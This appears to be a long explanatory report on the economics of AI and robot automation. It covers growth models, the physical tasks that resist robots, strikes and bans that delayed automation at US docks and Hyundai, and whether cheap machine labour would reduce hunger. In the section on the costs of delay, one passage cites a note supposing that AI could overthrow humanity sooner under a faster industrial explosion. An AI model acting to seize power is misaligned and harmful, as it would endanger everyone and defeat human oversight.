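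If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model stops working once machines do everything.

Other drafts give different dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their differing views on weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come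 sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

The date at which the hard tasks are automated matters more here than how easily other tasks can substitute for them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in US business each year, and about 4% in the computer industry. These rates are far below the 50% a year needed to keep output doubling annually once the easy tasks are automated, if production requires tasks in fixed proportions. But they come from machines that engineers had to design separately for each job. An AI that could learn almost any job would take over many tasks at once, and historical averages are no guide to that. Jones and Tonetti's projections are therefore a better guide to AI that improves gradually than to what would happen after AGI.

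### When growth would take off anyway

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek reviewed the models that economists use for this question. They found that growth would accelerate dramatically if machines could substitute for workers well enough, which in most models means an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour above one. If machines could replace workers completely, growth could be very fast even without new inventions.

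Automating research alone would not guarantee such growth. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the number of researchers must grow about three times as fast as technology improves. On those figures, automating only research would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. A burst of rapid progress could still come first, and it might produce the robots that automate everything else.

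A bottleneck also takes time to appear. If a country had 10 million workers and robots that could each replace one person at 90% of tasks, people would still do most of the work when the first robots arrived. Each additional robot would free somebody for the other 10%, so it would be as useful as an additional worker. This would continue until there were 90 million robots and all 10 million people did the remaining tasks. Production would by then be ten times as high whatever the elasticity, which would only determine how much more the country could gain from building further robots.

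Machines might also multiply quickly without making people much richer. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but consumer goods still require human labour that nothing can replace. The number of machines then grows explosively while consumption grows slowly. This explains part of the disagreement between Binder and the economists, since he forecasts physical output and they mostly forecast income. Binder accepts that babysitting and singing would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but argues that this would not stop factories from multiplying.

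Bottlenecks in services weaken the commercial incentive to build automated factories more than the military one. A company needs customers, and households that already had plenty of manufactured goods might prefer to spend more on childcare. A government that wanted drones and artillery shells would not need customers.

Natural resources could also become a bottleneck. They now account for less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that if that share stayed the same, automating all labour would still raise the growth rate more than tenfold. A resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth, but they think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

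Another objection, from Benjamin Jones, is that more machines do not always produce more of what people want. Doubling the number of self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and the added traffic might make the journey slower. This objection is strong for transport in rich countries but weaker for housing, clean water or electricity, because most of the world could use a lot more of these.

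New human jobs might appear as old ones disappeared, as they have in the past. Trammell and Korinek doubt this could continue forever, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that had all of them could do any new job too.

Treating work as a set of separate tasks may be misleading, because doing one task can make the next one easier. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to send him an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI could have written the email, but she would then have needed time to learn what it said before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Similarly, a plumber who has just traced a leak through a wall knows where to cut, and might lose time explaining this to a robot. Trammell concludes that the gains could arrive later than task models imply, and then more suddenly,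 once machines could do the whole job.

The remaining tasks would also become more valuable to automate. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and everyone works on the other 10%. Automating half of the remaining tasks would multiply output by four. Wages for that work would also have risen, because everything else depended on it. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Bottlenecks would therefore shift the reward from building more of the existing robots to inventing ones that could do the remaining tasks, such as wiring a house.

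This is a reason to expect pressure towards full automation, but it does not show that engineers would achieve it quickly. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises a review of the arguments for economic growth of 30% a year or more. The review concludes that such growth might not happen if people still had to do about a quarter of all tasks and the other tasks depended heavily on that quarter. It puts the odds of growth that fast this century at about even.

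### Which physical tasks would resist

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep doing several jobs for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An economy trying to build as many machines as possible could manage without robot nurses, but it would need electricians.

Binder examined the work that such an economy would need, most of it in heavy industry. He used O*NET, a US database of what jobs involve, to split each occupation into activities, then weighted the activities by the number of people who do them. About a third of the work needs movement and manual dexterity. Of that third, half is factory work, 32% is outdoor work and 18% is maintenance and repair.

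| Type of work | Share of the total | What Binder thinks could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, coordination and tasks that automation would make unnecessary | just over half | AI without a body |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Measuring, inspecting and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones and small walking robots |
| Manual work in factories | about 17% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled robots |
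| Manual work outdoors | about 11% | Construction machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

Factory work looks easiest to automate because engineers can redesign a factory around its machines. A robot does not need fingers to drive screws if engineers bolt a screwdriver to its arm. Specialised machines already drive screws, apply tape and splice wires, although a person usually has to bring them the parts. Wiring is the main exception. Machines can cut and strip the cables for a car, but none can lay out a complete set, because cables bend unpredictably and almost every set is different. Laboratory robots are only beginning to push single wires into clamps.

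Outdoor work involves mud, weather and uneven ground, but much of it is heavy work that needs little precision. Excavators already dig trenches, and pumps deliver concrete. Binder thinks engineers could fit arms to machines like these once an AI could control them. He didn't grade the construction tasks individually, so this is a judgement about what looks feasible. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose robot for building sites, which he attributes to the lack of an AI capable of operating one.

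Repair is harder to automate because breakdowns vary and the broken part is often hard to reach. A mechanic may have to undo a connector behind a metal plate by touch alone. Binder expects automation to lag longest in repair. His main answer is to avoid repairing equipment in place. Airlines and data centres already remove a whole faulty unit and mend it on a bench, and new factories could use modules that a machine can unplug. Old buildings and equipment would still need people to repair them, or would be scrapped sooner.

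The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody has yet made a robot hand that can handle a wide variety of objects well, and that the current generation of humanoids will not learn to do it. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and robots are usually trained without any attempt to reproduce what those receptors sense. If Brooks is right, companies could collect any number of videos of people working and still lack the touch information that the work depends on.

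Binder agrees that no robot matches the human hand but thinks most jobs do not require a hand that good. People with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy and grip too hard, yet they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. This is good evidence that simple handling does not require fingertip sensation, but it is weaker evidence about robots, because people with numb fingertips can still feel resistance through the muscles of the hand and arm and have a lifetime of practice at handling objects. Sight also cannot guide a hand that is hidden from view, such as one reaching behind a metal plate.

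Clumsiness alone would not stop automation. If competition pushed the price of robot labour down to a few dollars an hour, a robot that took five times as long as a $30-an-hour worker would still be cheaper. The disagreement with Brooks matters only for tasks that a robot could not complete reliably at any speed.

Recent results contradict Brooks on some tasks that once looked too hard for robots. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of challenges he judged to be beyond the robots of the time. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder set, and no robot had completed it when Binder wrote about it in 2026.

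Robot demonstrations so far mostly involve light work in homes and on tables. Few show robots using tools or applying much force, and companies choose which videos to release. A demonstration in which a person controls the robot remotely can show what the hardware could do with better software. In a Wall Street Journal test, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used the humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher and fold laundry. The test suggests that software limits household robots more than their hands do, but it does not show that the same hands could replace a pump in a chemical plant.

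Binder guesses that engineers trying to automate everything today would fail at a few percent of tasks. If those tasks made up 3% of labour and everyone could learn to do them, production in fixed proportions could grow about 33-fold. If they made up 20%, the limit would be fivefold. Even fivefold growth would be enormous for a company or an army, but further growth would require automating tasks such as wiring cars and mending old pipes.

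## The case that societies can refuse or delay automation that pays

Even if engineers automated the last hard tasks and robots paid for themselves within months, workers could still strike, voters could elect politicians who promise a ban, and regulators could refuse permits. Binder doubts that such refusals could hold everywhere: "Someone would say yes." The founders of Mechanize go further. The Cosmos Institute quotes their prediction that AI agents able to replace workers completely "will inevitably be created" because they would be so useful.

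Acemoglu thinks the outcome is more open. He argues in *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (geopolitique.eu, 2024) that little about technological progress is automatic, and that its course depends on institutions, the type of technology and who controls it. Davidson and Hadshar also allow for such a choice in their Forethought note.

Past refusals give a rough test of Binder's claim. If he is right, the refused activity should have moved somewhere more permissive fairly soon, and the place that refused it should have come under pressure to allow it.

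### Who loses and who decides

Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) is a history of how societies have treated machines that threaten jobs. He explained the title in an interview, Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019): until the Industrial Revolution, rulers often blocked or banned new machines, so technology spread and economies grew slowly. Rulers did this partly because craft guilds had a lot of political influence and would not tolerate anything that threatened their members' jobs.

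Frey separates labour-enabling technology, which makes workers more productive and creates new kinds of jobs, from labour-replacing technology, which takes people's jobs and forces them to retrain or look for other work. An LSE review of his book quotes his view that whether workers lose their jobs to robots depends on "the societal distribution of political power".

Workers who would lose their jobs to automation can block it because each of them has far more at stake than each person who would benefit. Suppose automated cranes would replace 10,000 dockworkers who each earn $100,000 a year, and competition forces ports to pass the whole saving of $1 billion on to customers. In a country of 340 million people, that is about $3 a year each. The dockworkers have good reason to pay union dues and go on strike, but hardly anyone would write to a politician in favour of the cranes to save $3 a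 year.

The companies that own the cranes are also few and well organised, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Workers also need a way to make the machines cost more than they save. A strike can do this because it stops a company's income now, while the machines would save money only over several years. Political allies also help. Donald Trump supported American dockworkers' stance on automation after a meeting at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024, according to Just Style.

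### England's knitting frames and power looms

Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) retells one of the best-known refusals. Lee built a machine for knitting stockings in 1589, but Elizabeth I refused him a patent. The story usually says she wanted to protect hand knitters. Other writers dispute this, and a patent may have been unwelcome because there were already many monopolies.

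Lee took the machine to France about two decades later. After his death his brother brought most of the frames back, and by 1750 England had around 14,000 frames. So another country accepted the machine, and England eventually did too. The refusal may have protected hand knitters from competition for a generation.

By the late eighteenth century, English workers could no longer count on the government. They attacked machines in Lancashire and the Midlands between 1778 and 1780, and in 1792 handloom weavers burned down a Manchester factory that had 24 power looms. History Cooperative lists riots against the flying shuttle, a device for faster weaving, as late as 1813. These sporadic attacks did not stop mechanisation. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an old economic history, the machines that rioters attacked in Yorkshire did cheaper and better work, and Parliament had treated the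 rioters' position as untenable.

The guilds Frey describes seem to have been most effective when rulers in many places had similar reasons to refuse labour-saving machines, which left inventors with few places to go. This supports his argument, although slow growth before the Industrial Revolution had other causes too.

A book review of *The Technology Trap* objects that unions now have much less power than the guilds did, and that governments now care a great deal about international competitiveness. This seems right for most industries, but a few unions can still shut down something a whole country depends on.

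### Twelve years without fully automated docks

The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a contract that raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, as Fortune (2025) reported. The contract also limits automation until 30 September 2030.

The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which would still allow a machine that a person controls from an office. But employers may not use remote control for the big cranes that load and unload ships.

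Employers can introduce other new technology, but they must first notify the union and negotiate with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If that fails, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to make a binding decision. An employer facing determined opposition could therefore expect an answer in about seven months, plus the time the hearings take, which is a fairly short delay for a crane that might last for decades.

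The union also limits how companies use machines that it does not ban, such as the stacking cranes that move containers around the yard. Operators may control new stacking cranes remotely, but the terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Without this rule, a company might have one person supervise several cranes.

An employer that breaks the technology rules has to pay $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, about what 29 dockworkers would earn at the final top rate for 2,000 hours each. An employer that could replace several hundred people at a terminal might find that worth paying. The union also has the right to stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a more serious deterrent.

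S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract, which USMX dates from October 2018, also prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment. If the current contract runs its full term, employers will have gone at least twelve years without either. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that the new contract allows limited automation in return for job guarantees. The new contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports.

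Automation did go ahead on the West Coast, where a different union had allowed it in earlier contracts. Such concessions can be hard to reverse. The union tried to make up for them in 2023 with little success, according to S&P Global, though it did get a say in how many mechanics work at automated terminals.

The West Coast terminals automated under their own agreements, so they are not a clear case of work moving from a place that refused machines to one that allowed them. Cargo for New York could land in Los Angeles and cross the country by rail, but the journey would usually cost far more than an automated crane saves. Nursing and house repairs also have to happen where the customers are. A ban on machines in this kind of work can last a long time without driving the work away. Factory work can move more easily, because a company can make goods elsewhere and ship them in.

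### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor's dispute with its South Korean union shows what can happen when a company can move work elsewhere. In January 2026, the company presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would begin using the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. On 22 January, the union declared that no robot would enter a production line without its agreement. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall* called the union the first at a global carmaker to openly oppose humanoids on production lines.

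The union argued that three workers covering a job around the clock cost about 300 million won ($208,000) a year. Industry estimates put the price of an Atlas robot at about 200 million won and its maintenance at 14 million won a year. If one robot could replace all three workers, it would pay for itself in a little over eight months.

A robotics researcher told The Korea Herald that Atlas would need at least four to five years to become useful in a factory, and much longer to earn a reasonable return. The union was resisting a robot that it expected to pay off later, so the case is little evidence of how long a company would hold back one that was already profitable.

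*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of voting workers authorised a strike in June, and that their demands included a veto over the robots. On 21 August the union held its first full strike in ten years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* cites industry estimates that the stoppages disrupted production of 55,200 vehicles and cost 2.3 trillion won in sales. That amount would buy 11,500 Atlas robots, although lost sales are not the same as lost profit. The workers were also striking for bigger bonuses and a later retirement age, so only part of the pressure was about robots.

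Hyundai's union did better on pay than on robots. The deal its members approved on 31 August raised pay and committed the company to hiring 500 technical workers by 2028, but the reported terms include no veto over robots. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes* reported that the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reported that they also agreed to share information on new projects and called robotics and physical AI essential.

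Hyundai had chosen Georgia before the union's declaration. The plant there has the practical advantage of being closer to Boston Dynamics, but it also faces no union resistance. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*, reported that the union was already complaining that production was moving there from Korea. Hyundai plans to raise the plant's capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, so a union that keeps robots out of Korean plants could end up protecting jobs in factories that make fewer cars.

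Other carmakers have tried humanoid robots where they met little opposition. Chea (2026), in *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, lists trials at Tesla in Texas, where there is no company-wide union, and at the Chinese carmaker BYD. BMW used one for eleven months in South Carolina, and Mercedes-Benz was testing another in Hungary. Chea presents the German companies as evidence that strong unions need not object, and Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told her that German unions support the robots. German unions may support them, but the BMW and Mercedes-Benz trials both took place outside Germany.

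Hyundai's union has given way before. It fiercely opposed "smart factory" technology when a government programme introduced it in 2014, but the company now uses it throughout its operations, including at its largest Korean plant. Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer at Kyonggi University, told The Korea Herald that companies often test technology at overseas plants, so it is already proven by the time it reaches Korea. If Atlas follows the same path, the union's refusal will have delayed its arrival in Korea by some years and given the union time to bargain over the terms.

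### Refusals by whole countries

National governments can do more than unions, and some have refused valuable technologies for decades. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. None of these is mainly about replacing workers, so they are evidence about whether societies can turn down large gains in general.

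Nuclear power is the clearest case. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that limits on reactors have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year and caused thousands of deaths a year. Italy bans nuclear power. The United States allows it, but the paper estimates that safety rules have made plants there ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three instances of resistance: the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors.

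Nuclear reactors were far more acceptable in France than in neighbouring Italy, but France's example did not persuade Italy, which by 2023 had refused nuclear power for 36 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a country refusing a technology soon gives way once it sees a neighbour benefiting. As Shulman has pointed out, though, France's neighbours lost fairly little by using other sources of energy.

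Refusal also slowed the development of nuclear power. Each doubling of nuclear capacity used to reduce construction costs by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer new designs, so costs stopped falling in this way. The same could happen to robots if most large markets refused them. But China alone buys more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so manufacturers would still have most of their market to learn from even if every other country stopped buying.

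Geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is a more puzzling case. AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet no country had done it by 2023, and opposition from scientists and activists had prevented even small experiments.

Part of the explanation is that a country would pay the whole cost while sharing the benefits with everyone else. But on these figures, a country that received just 1% of the benefits would at least break even, so fear of side effects and of other countries' reactions must matter too. The benefits are also less certain than the figures suggest, partly because opponents stopped the experiments that would have tested them.

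Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them if they approve something that goes wrong but rarely give them credit if it goes well. Nobody holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they turn something down. AI Impacts suggests this is one reason ethics boards seldom allow trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

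AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own evidence is that nobody may have been able to capture most of the value, in which case the temptation was much smaller than the totals imply. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The same is probably true of robots, at least for the first firms to buy them.

### Delaying, shaping and preventing

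People who refuse automation can delay it, so that the same machines arrive later. They can also shape it, by changing how employers use the machines or who shares in the gains, or prevent it, so that the machines never arrive.

| Refusal | How long it lasted | Did the activity go elsewhere? | Did the refusing place give way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent for Lee's knitting frame | About two decades before he left England | Yes, to France | Yes | Delay |
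| Fully automated docks on the US East and Gulf coasts | At least 12 years, if the contract runs to 2030 | No clear move | Only on limited automation | Delay and shaping |
| Humanoid robots in Hyundai's Korean plants | Since January 2026 | Planned for Georgia from 2028 | The union settled without a reported veto | Probably delay |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 36 years by 2023 | Already in France | No | Prevention within one country so far |

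Binder's claim holds up fairly well for machines that make goods a company can ship. It is less reliable for any particular place, since Italy refused reactors for decades and American ports may go without full automation until at least 2030. None of the four cases shows people keeping a profitable machine out of every country.

Small countries may be unable to fill the gap. Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that innovation needs educated people, capital and the rule of law, and that countries which flout international rules or norms rarely attract it. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, so a refusal by the few countries capable of inventing general-purpose robots would work best before anyone had built them. Those countries would also have to agree to refuse.

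The gains from full automation would be much larger than in any of these cases. Replacing coal with nuclear power might save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, which is well under 1% of its output, while Binder's automated economy would double its output roughly every year. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman discusses cities such as New York and San Francisco, where legal limits on building have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. He still expects rapid building after AGI because the payoff would be far greater. He adds that cheap AI lawyers would help builders handle the paperwork, and that AI advisers could help politicians and voters adjust the rules. The point about lawyers seems weaker, since opponents could hire them too.

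Larger gains could also make it easier to pay people to stop objecting. If a warehouse machine saves its owner $25,000 a year and the displaced worker takes a job that pays $10,000 less, the owner could make up the difference and still keep $15,000. Under full automation, there might be no other job to take. The worker would then lose the whole wage, and the owner could save at most that wage by making the same amount with a machine. Full compensation would therefore have to come out of extra production. A fast-growing automated economy would have plenty of that, but someone would need the power to claim a share of it for the workers.

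Workers may have less of that power after automation than before it. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. In 2024, dockworkers could close the ports to get the terms they wanted. If they had waited until the cranes were automated, they would have had little to bargain with except their votes. Binder argues that governments, too, have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that machines would remove this need.

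## Whether cheap machine labour would relieve hunger and disease

Keeping robots out of a port or a car plant protects the people who work there, but it may deprive others of things the robots would have made. If machines did all physical work, a house or a clinic might cost little more than its land, materials and energy. Farms could grow and ship food without paying anyone, and an old person who now gets half an hour of help a day could have it at any hour. Some people die because they lack these things, so anyone who expects automation to provide them can argue that more people will die for each year it is delayed.

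The United Nations estimates that about 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, many from causes that medicine can already prevent or treat. If full automation would prevent half of these deaths, reaching it a year later would mean 2.4 million more children dying. If child deaths fell by 3% a year for other reasons, a one-year delay a decade from now would mean about 1.8 million more deaths.

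Hurrying could also cause deaths. Davidson and Hadshar point out in their Forethought note that a faster industrial explosion would mean AI could overthrow humanity sooner. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so on the same assumptions, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 3,500. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely, and waiting a year would not necessarily reduce them.

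The guess that machines would prevent half the deaths matters more than any of this arithmetic. Even if everything went well, abundance would take time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output that doubled every year would grow tenfold in 3.3 years. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months and take five and a half years to grow tenfold. Binder allows about a decade after full automation. In the early years, a village that wanted a clinic would have to compete with robot factories for builders and machinery.

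### Who goes hungry, and why

Feeding people takes far less than making them rich. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World*, an annual report by five UN agencies, defines hunger as regularly getting too little energy from food for a normal, active life. The 2026 edition estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were hungry in 2025, according to WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). About 309 million of them were in Africa and 292 million in Asia. The true total could be between 608 million and 696 million, and the central estimate is still 61 million higher than in 2019, according to Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026).

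The agencies expect the number of hungry people to fall to between 510 and 520 million by 2030, even without general-purpose robots. Many more people get enough calories but eat badly. About 2.69 billion people cannot afford a healthy diet, including two-thirds of Africans.

The world as a whole has enough food. Farms and fisheries supplied 3,016 calories per person per day in 2023, according to *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, a brief from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Aid agencies base emergency rations on 2,100. People ate 45% of the world's cereals directly, and animals ate 35%. If each of the 645 million hungry people lacked 500 calories a day, making up the shortfall would take about 1.3% of the existing supply.

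Africa has much less food to spare. Its supply was 2,556 calories per person a day in 2023 and had barely changed since 2010. FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, told a United Nations press conference that shops and households waste about 19% of food (*Press Conference by Máximo Torero Cullen*, 2026). If Africans wasted that share, they would have about 2,070 calories each, which is too little even if everyone got the same amount. Growing or importing more food would therefore help in Africa in a way it would not in Europe, where the supply is 3,490 calories.

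A separate count covers acute food insecurity, in which people need urgent help to eat. FAO and the UN World Food Programme's *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026) found 266 million people in this position in 47 countries and territories in 2025. The number is lower than in 2024 mainly because the report covered fewer countries. Two-thirds of these people live in ten countries, according to UN Geneva's *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (2026). The Food Security Portal groups the numbers by the main cause of each country's crisis.

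| Main cause | Countries and territories | People | What cheap machine labour could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 147.4 million | Rebuild afterwards, but not open a blocked road |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million | Dig canals and wells, build flood defences and grain stores |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million | Lower the cost of food, but possibly wages too |

Machines could do most about hunger caused by the weather. Building an irrigation canal is mostly digging, and many places that need one cannot afford the labour. But conflict accounts for over half of acute hunger. In countries where conflict was the main cause, the number of people in acute need rose from around 74 million in 2018 to over 147 million in 2025, according to *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises* (Food Security Cluster, 2026).

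Famine struck parts of Gaza and Sudan in 2025, the first time monitors had confirmed two famines in one year. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote in his foreword to FAO and WFP's report that hunger is increasingly a weapon of war. Driverless lorries would not solve this problem, because an army that wants people to starve can stop them as easily as lorries with drivers.

### Sen's argument about who can get food

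In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve when there is enough food. He used the term "entitlement" for the food and other goods that a person can lawfully obtain. People can grow food, buy it with money from work or from selling things, or receive it from relatives or the state. Someone starves when these sources together provide too little to live on, however much food is in the shops.

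Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice. Farm labourers' wages did not keep up, so a day's work bought less and less rice. Farmers who grew their own rice suffered much less.

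Later writers, including the economist Peter Bowbrick, argued that the harvest statistics were unreliable and that the shortage had been worse than Sen thought. Even if they are right, the shortage alone doesn't explain why so many labourers died while most of their landowning neighbours survived.

Automation could make food cheaper and still leave a labourer's family hungry if her wage falls by more than the price of food. Suppose she earns $4 a day and her family's food costs $3. If automation halves the price of food but also cuts her wage to $1, she can't afford the $1.50 she now needs to feed them. The World Bank (2026) likewise says that whether people can afford a healthy diet depends on their incomes as well as on prices.

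Sen described the Bengal famine of 1943 as a boom famine, because the people who starved were competing for food with others whose incomes had risen. The early years of Binder's build-out would also be a boom, with investors bidding for the natural gas used to make nitrogen fertiliser and for the lorries and fuel that move food. Labourers in poor countries that did not share in the investment could face higher food prices for several years before robots lowered them. Famine is unlikely in most places, since governments now watch for the signs.

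Sen acknowledged that his theory covers lawful ways of getting food and largely leaves out looting and blockades. It is most useful for explaining hunger caused by economic shocks and bad harvests, and less useful for explaining hunger in Gaza or Sudan.

### How far food prices could fall

The best published cost figures are American. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026) traces what US consumers spend on domestically produced food back to everyone who supplied it. Salaries and benefits made up 47.1 cents of each dollar spent on groceries in 2024, and 59.1 cents of each dollar spent on eating out. These amounts cover everyone in the domestic supply chain, from fruit pickers to accountants, so eliminating these labour costs would require AGI for the office work as well as robots for the rest.

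If all this labour became free, competition passed the whole saving on to shoppers, and nothing else changed, groceries would cost 47% less. Robot labour would not be quite free, but if it cost a tenth as much as human labour, groceries would still cost 42% less.

| What changes | Food | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm work becomes free | All US food | Under 7% |
| All labour costs a tenth as much | US groceries | 42% |
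| All labour becomes free | US groceries | 47% |
| All labour becomes free | US meals out | 59% |
| All labour becomes free | All US food | 54% |
| All labour becomes free and property income halves | All US food | 70% |

The last row allows for cheaper buildings and equipment. Property income, which includes profits and rent, takes 32.7 cents of the average food dollar, and much of it pays for things that robots could build more cheaply. But rent for good farmland might rise, since robots cannot make more of it. On the other hand, salaries leave out the work of farmers and shopkeepers who live off their profits, so labour's true share is somewhat higher than the share used in the table.

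Using robots only on farms would make little difference to what Americans pay for food, because farms add only 6.7 cents of value to each food dollar. Most of the labour comes after food leaves the farm. For groceries, the largest wage bill is in wholesaling, retailing, transport and storage, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *2024 Food Dollar factor costs by sector and outlet*. Automating shelf-stocking and lorry unloading would therefore matter more than automating crop picking.

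Other countries have a similar pattern. In 61 middle- and high-income countries, farmers received 27% of what people spent on food at home, according to *Most food spending supports processing, not farmers* (2021). FAO's *New data tool explores where the “food dollar” goes* gives about 20% for 65 countries, with nearly half going to shops and wholesalers. The UN agencies' 2026 hunger report puts the share arising after food leaves the farm at 70 to 75%. None of these sources gives the part of that share that is wages in the poorest countries, which a calculation for hungry people would need.

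If the American figure held everywhere, the average cost of a healthy diet would fall from $4.28 a day, adjusted for local prices, to $2.26. Someone living on $3 a day, the international line for extreme poverty, could then just afford one, with 74 cents left for everything else. That would be a huge improvement, but the calculation probably overstates how much robots would help such a person.

Robots would reduce food costs first in countries with high wages and little hunger, because poor countries already have cheap labour. A $30,000 robot has to earn about $1 an hour even if it never stops working, so a farmhand paid 50 cents an hour is cheaper. Farm work is also seasonal, and a robot with only 2,000 hours of work a year would have to earn $4.50 an hour. Even if it worked twice as fast as a person, the farmhand would be cheaper. Poor countries would gain early on mainly through cheaper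 imports, but imported staples might not get much cheaper, since the big exporters already grow them with very little labour.

Staples account for half the calories in a healthy diet but only about a sixth of its cost, while fruit, vegetables and animal products make up nearly 70%, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). Machine labour looks most useful to the poor in supplying fruit and vegetables, because they spoil. Torero told the United Nations press conference that these foods cost more than twice as much in remote areas of many countries as in major cities, because of bad roads, weak transport and heavy losses after harvest.

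Those losses are about 30% for fruit and vegetables, so a trader has to buy 1.43 kilos for each kilo that reaches a customer. If better roads and cold stores cut the losses to 10%, the trader would need only 1.11 kilos, and the cost per kilo sold would fall by 22% even if farmers' prices stayed the same. Such a district could gain more from using robots to build roads than from using them on farms.

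Energy and fertiliser would still limit how cheap food could get. Torero said that the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off between a quarter and a third of key farming inputs, such as natural gas and sulphur, and that new plants to replace them take three to four years to build. Cheap machine labour might shorten the building time, but new plants would still have come too late to relieve hunger in 2026.

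### Delivering treatments that already exist

Much illness in poor countries comes from diseases that doctors can already treat or prevent, so the difficulty is getting treatment to patients. The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Robots that could clean wounds, give injections and lift patients would help make up for that shortage.

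Robot nurses might arrive late, because nursing combines dexterity with constant contact with frail people. Building pipes, sewers, clinics and roads takes much less delicacy. Clean water prevents diarrhoea, and digging a trench for a water pipe is among the easier jobs to automate, so machines could help prevent disease before they can nurse patients.

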